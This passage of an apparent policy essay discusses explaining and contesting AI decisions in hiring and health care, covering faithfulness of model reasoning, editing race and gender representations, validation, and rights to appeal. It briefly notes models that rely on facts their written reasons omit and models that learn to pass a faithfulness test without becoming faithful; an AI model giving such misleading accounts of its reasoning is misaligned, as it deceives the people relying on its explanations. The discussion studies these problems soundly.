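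Luo and colleagues assume that a model often should not use the facts it relies on without mentioning. This assumption suits hiring better than medicine. Their method would have deleted the description of the mental state of the 19-year-old who refused to eat, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet never cited it. Her doctor would have received a more complete explanation of an answer that ignored an important fact. Luo and colleagues did not test medical questions.

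Developers can instead train a model to give better reasons. Luo and colleagues describe two methods. One rewards reasoning that lets another model predict the answers to altered questions. The other makes the information behind an answer pass through the written reasoning. Both need access to the model's weights, which most employers and hospitals do not have. A model trained against a test may also learn to pass it without becoming more faithful elsewhere, so examiners should keep some tests out of training.

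A third approach edits the model's internal representations. Karvonen and Marks move the representation of race and gender to a neutral midpoint, which removes most of their influence on the model's decisions. The written reasons don't improve, but leaving race and gender out of them becomes more accurate. A simpler edit, which deleted the representation entirely, left the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers.

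Karvonen and Marks tested only race (Black and white) and gender (male and female). An employer would need separate evidence for age and disability, and could not edit a commercial model without access to its internals. A hospital usually should not make such an edit, because a patient's sex and age often matter to the diagnosis.

### Relying on validation

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued in 2021 that current explanation methods cannot reassure a doctor or patient about an individual decision, and that health systems should rely on rigorous validation instead. Hospitals would test a system on patients whose data it was not trained on, including patients from other places, and check its results for different groups of patients. The reasoning is the same as in London's comparison with drugs that work though no one knows why.

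Test scores can overstate how well a model works, however. With all 39 facts from the health survey, every model that Bin Tareaf and colleagues tried scored about 0.89. Two of those facts, an earlier diagnosis of angina or coronary heart disease and a chest CT scan, may have resulted from the heart trouble that the model was supposed to detect. Without them, every model scored about 0.84. An average can also hide differences between groups. At one cut-off, the readable model detected 89.0% of the men who had had heart attacks but only 75.4% of the women.

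Careful validation can find both faults, but the asthma pattern is harder to catch. Asthmatics in the test data had also received intensive care, so a model that rated them as low-risk would have predicted their survival correctly. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a summary of a talk about the pneumonia project, the speaker recalls that high accuracy on the test set was not enough to trust the neural network. A trial that used the model to decide whom to admit could have revealed the danger, but only by exposing patients to it. Validation therefore works best alongside some inspection of the model, and Ghassemi and colleagues themselves see a use for explanation methods in development and audits.

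Validation shows whether a technology works, which matters most to patients when they must choose whether to rely on it. It does not show whether the hospital used the wrong test result in a particular patient's case. Employers have fewer outcomes to validate against, but they can still compare rejection rates across groups. This helps to prove systematic discrimination, but an individual applicant does not learn from it why she was rejected or what to change.

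### A right to contest and a fresh decision

Kaminski and Urban argued in 2021 for an individual right to contest AI decisions, modelled on due process, alongside rules for systems as a whole. They distinguish schemes by how precisely the law sets out the procedure and whether it also gives people grounds that entitle them to win. If the law only tells an employer to "review" a rejection, the employer can decide what that means. A stronger law would set a deadline, let the applicant submit evidence, and require a reversal if the employer had used a forbidden criterion.

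This remedy suits an insurer's refusal to pay well, because an appeal depends on whether the policyholder needs the treatment. Medicare Advantage patients win most of their appeals, but they appeal few refusals, and people who receive no reasons may not realise they have a case.

The fresh decision must also be independent. People tend to follow biased recommendations, so a second recruiter or radiologist should decide without seeing the software's output. This takes staff time, and human reviewers have biases of their own.

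A job applicant needs the fresh decision before the employer fills the post, so the employer would have to review rejections before making an offer. A reviewer also has to look at the other applicants to judge her fairly.

Someone who gets a fresh decision may never learn what the model did or, if they lose, what to change. The model can also keep making the same mistake about people who never complain. A deployer could reduce that risk by recording every reversal and re-running those cases with the disputed facts changed, to check whether the same fault affected anyone else.
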